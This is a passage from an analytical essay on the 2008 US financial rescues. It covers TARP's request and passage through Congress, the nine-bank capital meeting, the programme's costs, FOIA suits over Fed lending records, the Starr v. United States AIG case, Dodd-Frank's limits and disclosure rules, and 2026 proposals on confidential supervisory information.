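They had in mind a fund of $500 billion. Outside economists expected American financial institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and Swagel thought the fund, together with capital the banks raised privately, would roughly offset those losses.

Every option needed an act of Congress, but the Treasury did not ask for one. The economy was still growing, and Swagel found it "unimaginable" that Congress would approve such a fund. He also doubted that the Treasury could have the fund without having to use it at once. Paulson and Bernanke could request it only by announcing that the financial system was about to collapse, and he writes that by then "it could well be too late."

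Congress passed one rescue law before a failure. On 13 July Paulson asked for the power to lend to and invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that financed much of the mortgage market. Congress agreed by 30 July. Officials hoped the power would calm investors and they would never need to use it. Less than six weeks later the government took control of both companies and promised each up to $100 billion. When Paulson returned in September with a larger request, members had recent reason to expect he would spend the money.

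### Three pages and $700 billion

On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke briefed congressional leaders in private. They described a severe threat to the economy and asked for authority to buy the assets that were making investors doubt the largest firms. Bernanke reportedly warned, "If we don't do this, we may not have an economy on Monday." The plan was already leaking. That afternoon Senator Charles Schumer had mentioned a "comprehensive solution", and share prices had jumped. Nobody at the Treasury could tell how much he knew.

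Two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets over two years, on terms that the Secretary would set. The Secretary would have to consider market stability and taxpayer protection, and report to Congress. Under section 8, his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency".

Swagel says the draft was a starting point for negotiation and that its brevity was a communications mistake. Kashkari was blunter, telling the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that officials knew they would "get one shot at this authority" and wanted "maximum firepower and maximum flexibility". Both men may be right, since Posner and Vermeule point out that a government may ask for more than it wants so that it has something to concede.

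Swagel explains the size of the fund by noting that American firms held about $1 trillion of whole loans and another $1 trillion of mortgage securities and similar products. Buying about a third of that seemed enough to restart trading, bring buyers' and sellers' prices closer together and add some capital. He does not say who proposed the figure or why it was $200 billion higher than in April. His reasoning shows why $700 billion seemed sufficient, but it is not an estimate of what the banks had lost or needed. Examiners had data for a better estimate, at least for the banks they supervised, but Swagel does not mention anyone using it. He writes that a similar number, the $100 billion promised to each mortgage company, "did not receive considered discussion across the building".

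### The House defeat and the second vote

Critics called the proposal a blank cheque that favoured investment banks over struggling homeowners. A group of economists wrote to congressional leaders on 24 September asking them not to rush. Leaders of both parties negotiated a much longer bill, which President Bush and both presidential candidates supported. The House rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205.

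About 60 percent of House Democrats and a third of House Republicans voted for the bill. An election was five weeks away, and voters disliked the bill. Representative Paul Ryan, a Republican who supported it, said his colleagues most wanted the bill to pass while they voted against it. Too many of them voted no, and the bill failed.

The Dow Jones index fell 778 points that day, and the broader S&P 500 fell almost 9 percent. Senate leaders then took up the bill, partly to pressure the House. They added about $150 billion of tax breaks, including one for makers of wooden arrows that was meant to win over Oregon's senators, and raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. The Senate passed the bill on 1 October by 74 to 25. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 to 171, with 58 more members in favour than on Monday, and Bush signed it at once.

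The fall in share prices was weaker evidence than it seemed that a second refusal would be reckless. News of Wachovia's near-collapse also came out on the morning of the House vote. The Dow regained much of the loss the next day, before either chamber had approved anything. Investors cared about the bill, but its passage did not reassure them, and the index fell 18 percent in the week after it became law.

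### What members were told and what officials knew

Paulson and Bernanke told Congress that credit markets were seizing up. Public data supported this central claim, so members did not have to rely on confidential information to assess it. Between 12 and 17 September, the overnight rate on asset-backed commercial paper rose from 2.4 to 5.7 percent. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds in two weeks.

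Members of Congress had no such check on the condition of individual banks. The New York Fed's lower rating of Citigroup and the OCC's letter to its managers were still secret. On 23 September, while asking senators for this law, Bernanke gave the first of his two explanations for Lehman's failure. His second was that officials had lacked the legal power to save the firm. If that is true, he was withholding one of the best arguments for the bill.

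Officials were also not fully open about what they might do with the money. Paulson asked for authority to buy bad assets, but his staff had listed share purchases as an alternative since April and had been working on a plan to invest in banks alongside private investors. Swagel insists that Paulson intended to buy assets and that there was no "bait-and-switch". But he also writes that a proposal to put capital into banks would have won no votes from House Republicans, who would have seen it as nationalisation. So even if Paulson was sincere, his staff knew that discussing the alternative openly could have led Congress to reject the bill.

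Swagel thinks the way officials proposed TARP contributed to the sudden stop in spending that autumn, because households heard the country's two senior economic officials predict disaster and then watched Congress fail to agree on a response. He adds that spending would probably have collapsed anyway as more firms weakened, and he leaves the size of the effect to future research.

### The conditions Congress added

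The final law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, gave the Treasury the $700 billion it had requested in its three-page proposal but added conditions.

| Condition | How it worked | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments | The Treasury could use $250bn at once and $100bn more without another vote. Congress could block the last $350bn by passing a joint resolution. | The president could veto the resolution |
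| Congressional Oversight Panel | Its members examined the Treasury's strategy and published reports | It could not order changes |
| Special inspector general | The office audited and investigated the programme | It could only recommend changes to the Treasury |
| GAO | It monitored the programme, reported every 60 days and audited the yearly accounts | It could only recommend changes |
| Judicial review | Courts could find a decision arbitrary and therefore unlawful | They could not issue injunctions against most of the Treasury's actions |
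| Warrants | Firms that sold assets gave the Treasury the right to buy their shares later at a fixed price | They made it harder to compare bids |

Congress normally has to vote before a department can spend money, but under the law's instalment rule it had to vote to block the last $350 billion. If the president vetoed that decision, Congress would have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

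The provisions on courts were confusing. Posner and Vermeule suggest that, read together, they prevented anyone from stopping a purchase in advance but let someone harmed by it seek relief afterwards. By then the Treasury would have spent the money, so removing section 8 changed less in practice than it might seem.

Negotiators spent most of their time on executive pay and warrants, and settled for modest limits on pay. At the insistence of congressional staff, the law also barred the Treasury from paying more for a mortgage security than the seller had paid. This rule was meant to prevent profiteering, but it also stopped investors from buying such securities from banks to resell to the Treasury at a profit, which would have taken them off the banks' books sooner.

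Members of Congress could refuse to pass the law for a few days and bargain over its terms, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials forced it through. But the bargaining barely changed the main decision. Congress did not reduce the sum or choose which firms would get help, and it expanded what the Treasury could buy. The Treasury Secretary could now buy any financial instrument if he judged this necessary for stability, though he first had to consult the Fed's chairman and notify congressional committees in writing.

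Congress did gain a great deal of information. According to GAO's *Financial Audit*, the Act required the programme to prepare annual financial statements and GAO to audit them. In the spring of 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking, "What is Treasury's strategy?" The panel could not compel a good answer, but it could ask the question publicly every few months. Nobody had a comparable duty to question the Fed about Bear Stearns or Lehman.

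### From buying bad assets to buying bank shares

The Treasury planned to buy mortgage securities through reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by offering lower prices. Economists objected that this would help banks only if the Treasury overpaid. Swagel replied that the announcement itself would raise prices. If a security trading at $40 rose to $50 on news of the programme, a bank that sold it to the Treasury for $50 would have $10 more capital than before the news, and the Treasury would have paid the market price.

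The example also shows why the Treasury changed its mind. The Treasury spends $50 to add $10 to the bank's capital, whereas buying $50 of new shares from the bank would add the full $50. As conditions worsened in early October, that difference outweighed Paulson's dislike of government ownership. Banks were charging one another about 3.4 percentage points more than a nearly riskless rate for one-month loans, compared with less than 0.1 before the crisis. Between Thursday 9 October and Monday 13 October, Treasury staff turned an early draft into finished terms for buying shares.

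Paulson cancelled the auctions on 12 November. The first auction might have taken place in December for a few hundred million dollars, and the Treasury expected to buy only $5 billion to $10 billion a month after that. Staff thought they needed at least $200 billion for the purchases to matter. By 12 November, the Treasury had set aside $250 billion for bank shares and $40 billion for AIG, which left $60 billion of the first $350 billion.

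The auctions would also have produced public prices for securities that banks were valuing by their own estimates, and many at the Treasury worried that low prices could make some banks look insolvent. Swagel thought the Treasury could manage this risk by buying more of each security to push up its price. Buying shares in the banks avoided the problem because nobody had to price the bad assets, but it left those assets on the banks' balance sheets. In August 2009, the Congressional Oversight Panel judged that an "overwhelming portion" of them probably remained there.

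Congress did not vote on the switch. A bill to help carmakers failed, and the Treasury then used TARP money to help them anyway. Posner and Vermeule think both decisions were lawful, because the Act defined a financial institution as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks, insurers and similar firms, and the carmakers had large lending businesses. Their reading is plausible, but few members who voted in October could have expected the Treasury to spend about $80 billion on the car industry.

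### The nine-bank meeting

On 12 October Paulson telephoned the heads of nine large financial firms and asked them to come to Washington the next day. The government wanted to buy $125 billion of their firms' shares. The special inspector general's audit, *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (SIGTARP, 2009), describes the meeting, which began at 3 p.m. Officials told the executives that they needed to accept the capital for the "good of the country". The Treasury had set aside nine private offices so that the executives could call their boards, and by 6.25 p.m. all nine executives had signed.

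The Treasury bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote, on generous terms. The dividend was 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that, and one executive recalled others calling the capital "cheap money". Swagel says the terms had to be attractive because the government had no legal power to force capital on a healthy bank. Yet a draft of Paulson's talking points included the warning that "your regulator will require it anyway". Supervisors can order a weak bank to raise capital, so the warning was hard to reconcile with the public description of the nine banks as healthy.

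| Firm | Capital ($bn) | Known signs of strain by 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 25 | Lower confidential rating since April |
| JPMorgan Chase | 25 | |
| Wells Fargo | 25 | Buying Wachovia |
| Bank of America | 15 | Buying Merrill Lynch |
| Merrill Lynch | 10 | Several quarters of large losses |
| Goldman Sachs | 10 | Moody's considering a downgrade |
| Morgan Stanley | 10 | Moody's considering a downgrade |
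| Bank of New York Mellon | 3 | |
| State Street | 2 | |

On 14 October Paulson called all nine firms "healthy institutions", and a joint statement with Bernanke and Bair also called them "healthy". Paulson later told SIGTARP that he had feared one of the nine might fail, and that he knew of no independent assessment of their condition. Bernanke said a few had been under stress. Geithner said officials had chosen the firms for their size and importance, without judging their strength.

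Smaller banks faced a stricter test than the nine firms. They applied through their regulators, who judged their viability largely from confidential examination ratings. The nine firms received about 61 percent of the programme's money. They got it first, and a Treasury committee retroactively approved most of the investments ten days later.

CBS News quotes the inspector general's warning that statements "less than careful or forthright" may undermine public support. The Washington Times (2009) quotes the audit's finding that TARP "lost credibility" when lending did not rise and Citigroup and Bank of America needed more help. Officials had a good reason not to single out a weak bank, since that could have started a run, but giving capital to all nine banks at once already dealt with that danger. Officials could truthfully have called the firms essential to the financial system, which was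 their actual reason for choosing them.

### What the programme cost

The last TARP investment ended in September 2023. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) puts total spending at $443.5 billion and the lifetime cost, after repayments and income, at $31.1 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) rounds the cost to $31 billion. Swagel, by then its director, signed the report.

| Use | Paid out ($bn) | Cost or gain ($bn) |
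|---|---|---|
| Banks and AIG | 313 | Gain of 9 |
| Car industry | 80 | Cost of 12 |
| Investment partnerships | 19 | Gain of 3 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | Cost of 31 |

Most of the net cost came from money spent helping homeowners, which the government never expected to get back. The partnerships were the part of the programme closest to its original purpose of buying bad assets.

The total leaves out $2.1 billion of administrative costs. It also leaves out $17.5 billion from AIG shares that the Treasury acquired outside TARP. Counting that money would reduce the cost to about $13.6 billion. A larger omission is the help banks received from the Fed's loans and the FDIC's debt guarantees. Without that help, some banks might not have repaid the Treasury.

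The accounts also do not measure the risk the government took. CBO notes that the final cost was near the low end of what was expected at the start. But an insurer that charges too little has given something away even if it never pays a claim, and Swagel concedes that the Treasury paid more for its shares than the investor Warren Buffett had paid for a stake in Goldman Sachs. The accounts also cannot show how much worse the recession would have been without the programme, or how much risk banks have taken since because they expect another rescue.

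### Posner and Vermeule on legislatures in a crisis

Posner and Vermeule argue that Congress could have done little else. They draw on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s, who held that legislatures "come too late" to crises. Before a crisis, few legislators have a reason to spend time on a remote danger. Once the crisis begins, a body with hundreds of members and elaborate procedures cannot keep up with events. The executive therefore acts under old laws, as the Fed did with section 13(3), and then asks for new powers. By then, doing nothing is unacceptable, the executive's plan is the only one ready, and legislative leaders fear being blamed for blocking it.

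They contrast this with the view they associate with James Madison, in which Congress deliberates and the Senate slows hasty demands. In 2008 the Senate instead used tax breaks to hurry the House along. The switch to buying bank shares fits their argument even better, because the executive made the most important policy choice after the vote.

The House's defeat of the rescue bill is the best evidence against the theory. Its proponents reply that Congress pushes back against the executive's requests but still grants far more power than existed before the crisis. That describes the outcome well, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. They say the theory would have failed if Congress had rejected the rescue altogether or run the purchases through its own committees, so almost any bargain short of that counts as support.

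The executive was partly responsible for Congress acting late in September, so their account of why Congress comes late also needs a qualification. In April the Treasury had a plan but chose not to ask for a law. Congress might well have refused, as Swagel expected, but when Paulson asked for powers over the mortgage companies in July, Congress granted them in less than three weeks.

Posner and Vermeule doubted the oversight bodies because those bodies could not compel the Treasury to do anything. The bodies could not dictate policy, but within a year the inspector general got Paulson and Bernanke to acknowledge that they had been less confident about the nine banks in private than in public.

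## Lawsuits, audits and new limits after the rescues

TARP had an inspector general who could question officials, but outsiders who wanted the Fed's records had to request them under FOIA and sue when the Fed refused.

### The Bloomberg and Fox lawsuits

In April and May 2008 the news organisation Bloomberg asked the Fed's Board for the borrower's name, amount, dates and collateral for individual loans. The requests covered the discount window, through which the Fed routinely makes short-term loans to banks, and three crisis programmes, including the PDCF. The Fed published totals for its programmes but had never named the borrowers.

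Bloomberg sued in November, and in December the Board formally refused to release 231 pages of staff reports that listed the loans. The Board relied mainly on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", rather than on the exemption for bank examinations.

The Fed's practical concern was stigma, as the government's lawyers Katyal, West and colleagues (2010) later explained to the Supreme Court in *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*. Healthy banks use the discount window, but the Fed also lends to banks that cannot borrow anywhere else, so outsiders may take any loan as a sign of distress. The Board predicted that naming borrowers would damage them and could cause runs. It expected that other banks would then avoid the Fed when they most needed to borrow, and that its programmes would fail in the next crisis.

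Two judges in the same New York district court disagreed about this argument. One ordered the Board to give Bloomberg the reports, and the other let it withhold similar records from Fox News. On 19 March 2010 a federal appeals court decided both cases against the Board.

The appeals court's decision depended on the words "obtained from a person". The Board argued that Reserve Banks granted these loans automatically, so the details came from the borrowers. Chief Judge Jacobs (2010), in *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, pointed out that the Board's own economist had described staff reviewing requests and checking collateral before approving a loan. He added that even an automatic loan did not exist until a Reserve Bank made it, and that the government does not obtain information about its own actions from others.

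The Board also argued that disclosure would make its lending programmes less effective, a reason two other appeals courts had accepted. Jacobs called the predictions of harm "plausible, and forcefully made". But courts usually defer to an agency's view of its own mission, so an agency that could withhold anything harmful to that mission could withhold almost anything. He wrote that the Board should ask Congress for such an exemption if it wanted one. The court held that the predicted harm did not entitle the Fed to withhold borrowers' names under FOIA. It did not decide whether naming them would cause runs.

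### Records held by the Reserve Banks

The Board had also declined to search the files of the twelve Reserve Banks, saying that a request to the Board was not a request to the banks. The collateral records were in those files, and the New York Fed had made many of the largest loans. Courthouse News reports that the appeals court ordered a search of some records that the Reserve Banks kept on the Board's behalf, but did not decide whether a Reserve Bank is itself an agency subject to FOIA.

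In *Checks and Balances*, Karlson (2010) argues that the Federal Reserve Banks are subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Reserve Banks carry out national monetary policy, and if FOIA does not apply to them, the Federal Reserve Board can keep a document from the public by leaving it at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Karlson would let the Reserve Banks protect information during negotiations, but would make them release historical records unless they could show imminent and specific harm to borrowers.

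The question mattered for the rescues because the legality of the Bear Stearns and AIG loans depended on the New York Fed's finding that they were adequately secured, and the New York Fed considered itself outside FOIA.

### What the releases showed

Congress settled most of the dispute before the courts had finished. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, required the Federal Reserve Board to publish details of its emergency lending since December 2007. On 1 December 2010 the Board released data on more than 21,000 transactions, including the names of the Primary Dealer Credit Facility's borrowers. Only the discount window loans were still in dispute.

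The Board then gave up the case, but the Clearing House Association asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. Saltzman and Giuffra's *Clearing House Association Joins Board of Governors of the Fed. v. Bloomberg* (2010) describes the association as a group of eleven of the largest financial institutions. Katyal and colleagues opposed the appeal on the government's behalf. They thought the appeals court had misread Exemption 4, but said the question would not come up again for such loans because Dodd-Frank now set the timetable for disclosure. The Supreme Court declined the case in March 2011. Later that month the Fed released 25,000 pages on discount window borrowers, according to Marketplace's *Fed releases 'secret' information*.

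Bloomberg's reporters found that foreign banks had taken at least 70 percent of the roughly $111 billion outstanding in the window's busiest week, in late October 2008. Dexia, a Belgian and French lender to local governments, had borrowed as much as $33.5 billion. Wachovia had $29 billion in outstanding loans from the window on 6 October, four days after its board accepted Wells Fargo's offer. That offer spared the FDIC any cost, but Wachovia still needed public loans to stay open until the sale closed.

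No bank run followed either release, but this is weak evidence against the Fed's prediction, because by then the panic had been over for more than a year and investors knew which banks had survived. The Great Depression provides a better test of what happens when borrowers' names come out during a crisis. In 1932 newspapers printed the names of some banks that had borrowed from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal emergency lender. The Fed economist Sriya Anbil later found that those banks lost more deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret.

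The Fed's other prediction, that banks would stop borrowing if they expected disclosure, has been less accurate. In March 2023 banks owed about $153 billion in discount window loans, well above the 2008 peak, although the law required the Fed to name them two years later. Some of them may still have waited too long to ask. But the evidence so far suggests that naming borrowers is dangerous during a panic and does little harm two years later.

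### Ball's suit for the legal memos

Ball, the economist who disputes the Fed's account of Lehman, wanted to know the reasoning behind the loans as well as the borrowers' names. He asked the Board for its lawyers' memos justifying loans to Maiden Lane and AIG, and for lists of the collateral. The Board refused, and he sued in 2013. His lawyers answered each of the Board's reasons for refusing in *Reply Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Patterson and Rosenbaum, 2013).

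| Record | The Board's reason for withholding it | Ball's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The two memos | They were internal advice given before a decision | The Board had adopted their reasoning, which made them its "working law" |
| Confidential facts in the Maiden Lane memo | They were protected as communications between lawyer and client | The facts concerned Bear Stearns, not the lawyers' client |
| About two pages on AIG in the other memo | They were confidential commercial information | The government had produced the information itself or required AIG to supply it |
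| Collateral lists | The Board had obtained them while examining the New York Fed | A Reserve Bank is not a "financial institution" under the examination exemption |

Ball's best evidence came from Alvarez, the Board's general counsel, who had told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that courts should defer to the memos as the Board's interpretation of its own statute. Patterson and Rosenbaum argued that an agency cannot ask for that deference while treating the interpretation as private advice. The Board replied that it had written a separate memo for each loan, so none of them stated a general policy. But if each memo applied to a single loan, it was also the only full statement of why that loan was legal.

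The Board's reason for withholding the collateral lists was weaker. The examination exemption exists largely to prevent runs, but a Reserve Bank's creditors have no reason to run because the bank can create the money it lends.

Ball never got the memos through his suit, so his 2016 study had to rely on the lawyers' memo about a different programme.

### Starr International v. United States

Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend but did not require it to, so Lehman's creditors had no realistic way to sue over its refusal. The most important court test of a rescue concerned AIG, which the Fed had saved. In 2011 Starr International, which was run by former AIG chief executive Maurice Greenberg and had been AIG's largest shareholder, sued the government on behalf of AIG's shareholders. It eventually sought about $40 billion.

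Starr mainly objected to the 79.9 percent stake in AIG that the government had demanded with the loan. It called the stake an illegal exaction, meaning that officials had taken property that no law allowed them to demand. It also argued that the government had taken private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. The government answered that AIG's directors had agreed to the terms and could have chosen bankruptcy.

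Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner all testified at the trial. In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that taking the stake had been illegal. Section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest, but it did not mention taking ownership of a borrower, and Wheeler did not think the Fed's general banking powers covered it. The directors' consent made no difference, because officials cannot gain a power by contract if Congress has not given it to them. The evidence included a September 2008 email in which one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it", and then asked who would challenge it.

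Wheeler awarded Starr nothing because he compared the shareholders' position with what they would have had without the loan. Suppose a hypothetical company's shares would be worth nothing in bankruptcy and $10 billion after a rescue, and the lender takes 80 percent of them. The old shareholders keep $2 billion of shares, which is more than they would have had in bankruptcy but less than if the lender had taken none.

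- Compared with bankruptcy, they have gained $2 billion.
- Compared with a loan that left their ownership alone, they have lost $8 billion.

Starr wanted the second comparison, but it assumes that the Fed, which had no duty to lend at all, would have lent on those terms. Under Wheeler's approach, a lender could demand almost anything from a firm near bankruptcy and never owe damages, a result Wheeler himself found troubling.

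Both sides appealed. In May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that Starr had no standing, meaning no right to bring the claim. The court reasoned that if the government paid too little for new AIG shares, the injury was to AIG, so only AIG could sue. AIG's board had considered joining the case in January 2013, when news of the idea caused public anger, but had decided against it. The appeals court threw out Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether he was right. It upheld his rejection of a smaller claim about a later change in AIG's share structure. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

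After the appeal, apparently no one could have challenged the government's stake in AIG in court. The company had accepted the terms and did not want to sue, its shareholders had no standing, and taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends money.

### Whether courts should review rescues

Posner and Vermeule think courts, like legislatures, come to a crisis late, know less than the executive and have little choice but to defer to it. At the other extreme, a court could hold the government to the same rules as a private lender and award full damages.

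Rasmussen and Skeel (2017), in *Governmental Intervention in an Economic Crisis*, reject both positions. The two law professors believe that rescues will happen as long as firms borrow. They think courts should not interfere during the emergency but should review officials' actions afterwards, more narrowly than they would review a private deal. They also think a court should say plainly where officials departed from the law, even if it orders nobody to pay. Otherwise, they argue, lawyers may treat an emergency shortcut as a precedent for ordinary transactions.

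They also suggest what officials should have to justify. In their view, forcing out a chief executive is acceptable because everyone can see it and private lenders do the same, but interfering in a firm's daily operations is not, because outsiders cannot easily see it. Wheeler objected that the Fed lacked legal authority, not that it lacked openness, so the AIG stake could pass their transparency test and still be illegal.

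The 2015 ruling was close to what Rasmussen and Skeel recommend, since it identified a violation and awarded no money. But their approach is hard to rely on. Starr spent years on the case because it hoped to win billions. If courts seldom award damages, few people will sue just to get an official statement that the government broke the law. But large awards would make taxpayers compensate the shareholders of firms that taxpayers had saved.

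GAO can give a legal opinion without waiting for someone to sue, though it cannot award damages. In April 2010, it questioned the agencies' broad reading of the systemic risk exception. Three months later, Congress narrowed the exception so that the FDIC could use it only when closing a bank. The Starr case, by contrast, ended with the legal question still open.

### Legality and legitimacy

In *To the Edge*, the political scientist Wallach (2015) doubts that lawful conduct makes the public accept a rescue. He defines legitimacy as a social fact, meaning whether people accept what the government did, not whether they should. Three decisions from the crisis show how far legitimacy can differ from legality.

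| Decision | Legal basis | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of money market funds, September 2008 | A strained reading of an old law, used to commit up to $50 billion | Almost no criticism |
| Purchases of bank shares, October 2008 | A law Congress had just passed | Heavy criticism, some of it lasting for years |
| Bonuses for AIG employees, March 2009 | Contracts that officials believed they had to honour | The greatest public anger of the crisis |

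Wallach concludes that legality is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy. Support from elected politicians, trust in the officials in charge and a belief that someone will hold them accountable for abuses also help, though none of these is indispensable. Wallach still rejects the view that law hardly matters in a crisis, because officials whom the public distrusts can quickly lose support if they openly disregard the law.

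The Starr case fits this account well. Wheeler found that the government had broken the law by being too harsh with AIG's owners, but most of the public was angry that the government had been too generous to AIG. The ruling therefore did officials little political damage.

Wallach also doubts that most people follow these matters closely enough to judge them. He suggests that even engaged citizens have never heard of Maiden Lane, and that they look to journalists, academics and members of Congress to see whether an action has met serious resistance. This limits what disclosure can do by itself. The releases of 2010 and 2011 mattered mainly because reporters, auditors and scholars such as Ball had the time and skill to use them.

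A weakness of Wallach's measure is that people cannot object to what they do not know about. The lack of protest in September 2008 about how the Fed had valued AIG's collateral did not mean that the public accepted it. The money market guarantee is a stronger example, because the Treasury announced it.

Wallach at first thought that many of the "loans" were disguised spending. As the loans were repaid and he learned more about earlier crises, he came to accept that officials need some discretion. He recommends clearer legal limits and a limited fund that the executive could spend in a financial crisis, so that officials would have less reason to stretch old laws.

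### The Dodd-Frank limits

Congress adopted the clearer limits but not the fund. Dodd-Frank lets the Fed lend under section 13(3) only through programmes with broad eligibility that the Treasury Secretary has approved in advance. The programmes must supply cash to the financial system rather than save a failing company. The Fed may not lend to insolvent borrowers, and the collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses. Under a rule the Fed finalised in 2015, a programme is broad only if at least five firms can use it.

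The Act also created a process, which officials had lacked in 2008, for winding down a large financial group such as Lehman. The FDIC can take over the group and borrow from the Treasury to pay for it. Rasmussen and Skeel give the borrowing limit as 10 percent of the firm's value before the takeover and 90 percent afterwards. If the firm cannot repay the money, other large financial companies must.

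Applied to 2008, the new rules would have stopped several of the rescues.

| Action in 2008 | Under the law since 2010 |
|---|---|
| Fed loan to Bear Stearns | Barred, because it was for one firm |
| Maiden Lane's purchase of Bear's assets | Barred, because it removed assets from one firm's accounts |
| PDCF | Allowed, if the Treasury Secretary approves |
| Fed loan to AIG | Barred, because it was for one firm |
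| FDIC guarantee of new bank debt | Allowed only if Congress approves |
| FDIC's share of the guarantee for Citigroup | Barred, because Citigroup's banks were still open |

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson argued in 2018 that Congress had taken away powerful tools and could leave officials unable to act quickly in the next crisis. Their objection is stronger against some limits than others. Requiring the Treasury Secretary's approval would have caused little delay in 2008, because Paulson took part in nearly all of the decisions. Requiring a vote in Congress could cause much more. Officials took about ten days to design the bank debt guarantee, and a vote like the House's rejection of the rescue law could have delayed or stopped it.

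The ban on loans to single firms matters most when one large firm fails before the rest. Had it applied in 2008, the Fed might have helped Bear by opening the PDCF a few days earlier. AIG would have been harder to help, because no broad programme for insurers existed and the Fed would have had to design one over a weekend while also deciding whether AIG was solvent. Officials could have used the new power to wind AIG down, but a wind-down can impose losses on creditors, which officials were trying to avoid.

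The pandemic partly tested the new limits. On 17 March 2020, only days after markets began to seize up, the Fed announced a new PDCF and a programme to buy companies' short-term debt, both with the Treasury's approval. The limits did not prevent a fast response. But the pandemic hit the whole economy at once, so broad programmes suited it, and officials did not have to rescue an individual failing investment bank or insurer.

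### When Congress and the public find out

Dodd-Frank also requires the Fed to report an emergency loan or programme to Congress within seven days of authorising it. The report must explain the decision and give the recipients, amounts and main terms. The Fed must then update Congress every 30 days on matters such as the collateral's value and the expected cost to taxpayers. If the Fed's chair asks in writing, only the leaders of the two banking committees see the borrowers' names, the amounts each borrowed and the collateral details. Congress had no right to a prompt report on the section 13(3) loans to Bear Stearns or AIG in 2008.

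The public has to wait longer. Katyal and colleagues set out the delays.

| Type of transaction | When the Fed must publish the details |
|---|---|
| Emergency lending between 1 December 2007 and 21 July 2010 | By 1 December 2010 |
| Later emergency programmes under section 13(3) | One year after the programme's authorisation ends |
| Later discount window loans and open market operations | By the last day of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter of the transaction |

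The Fed must publish each borrower's name, the amount borrowed, the interest rate, and the type and amount of collateral. This information is exempt from FOIA until the publication deadline, but the chair can release it earlier if that would serve the public interest without making the programme less effective. In 2020 the Fed published borrowers' names monthly for several programmes that Congress had funded.

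If the discount window rule had applied in 2008, the Fed would have had to publish details of the loans in Bloomberg's request by 30 June 2010. Bloomberg received them nine months later, after two and a half years in court. The rule for emergency programmes can be slower, because the one-year delay starts only when the programme ends. If a programme lasts three years, the public may wait four years to learn the name of its first borrower.

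The Act required GAO to audit the Fed's crisis lending once. Among other things, GAO had to examine whether the programmes had favoured particular firms and how the Fed had chosen its contractors. In July 2011 GAO reported that emergency loans had peaked at more than $1 trillion. It criticised the New York Fed for awarding large contracts without competition and for weak rules on conflicts of interest. It also found that staff lacked clear guidance on when to restrict lending to riskier borrowers. GAO may still audit how later emergency programmes operate, but it cannot publish borrowers' names before the Fed does.

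These rules cover loans, not supervisory findings. Dodd-Frank would have revealed how much Wachovia borrowed from the discount window, but not the rating its examiners had given it.

### The 2026 proposals on supervisory information

The rules on supervisory findings changed little until 2026, when two of the three main bank regulators proposed to relax them. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), published on 30 June, would be the agency's first major revision in about 30 years. It would let a bank share confidential information for business purposes without the FDIC's prior permission. Recipients could include the bank's lawyers, its majority shareholder, certain service providers and possible merger partners. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which the FDIC could sue to enforce, according to Morrison Foerster.

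The OCC (2026) followed on 5 August with a proposal to let banks share confidential supervisory information without approval in six situations, including merger talks and the hiring of senior executives. It conceded that its current rules give too much weight to secrecy and make it harder for the public to understand how it supervises banks. It also repeated old warnings that disclosure could cause bank runs and reduce candour.

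The OCC would claim supervisory information as its property only when it holds the information itself. It would also remove the reference to criminal penalties from its rules. The OCC says the threat of prosecution has discouraged lawful disclosure and may conflict with recent court decisions. It could still refer a case to prosecutors, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. The FDIC has not proposed to drop its reference to prosecution, according to Morrison Foerster.

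The merger provisions in the OCC's proposal address a problem from the Wachovia sale, when Wells Fargo could not assess Wachovia's loans in two days. Under the proposal, Wachovia could have shown its examiners' findings to Wells Fargo without first asking permission. That might have saved some time, although Wells Fargo would still have had to check the loans itself.

Investors and the public would gain much less. Both proposals would mainly let more businesses see confidential findings, which those businesses would have to keep secret. The OCC also plans to process some FOIA requests faster, but the exemption for bank examinations would remain because only Congress can change it. The FDIC's proposed 25-year rule for old records would let banks begin releasing findings from 2008 in 2033.

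CSBS, the state regulators' association, warned the FDIC that a bank could mistake a state agency's confidential information for the FDIC's and disclose it by accident. The Fed has not made a proposal like the FDIC's, although Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, has repeatedly suggested that it reconsider its rules, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

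In July, between the two proposals, the regulators tightened their handling of a narrower class of information. *For Examiner Eyes Only*, a page from the securities industry association SIFMA, links the change to cybersecurity incidents discovered at the Treasury in 2024 and the OCC in 2025. Examiners used to read sensitive records at the bank, but now they often receive digital copies, which hackers can steal from the agency.

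The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) covers material such as network diagrams, detailed results of security tests and succession plans. Banks can identify documents they consider highly sensitive, and examiners may read them on site or on the bank's systems instead of taking copies. The agencies also promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours of establishing that a serious breach had probably occurred and which banks it affected.

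| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank's lending limits and disclosure delays | In force since 2010 |
| Fed's rule on broad programmes | Final since 2015 |
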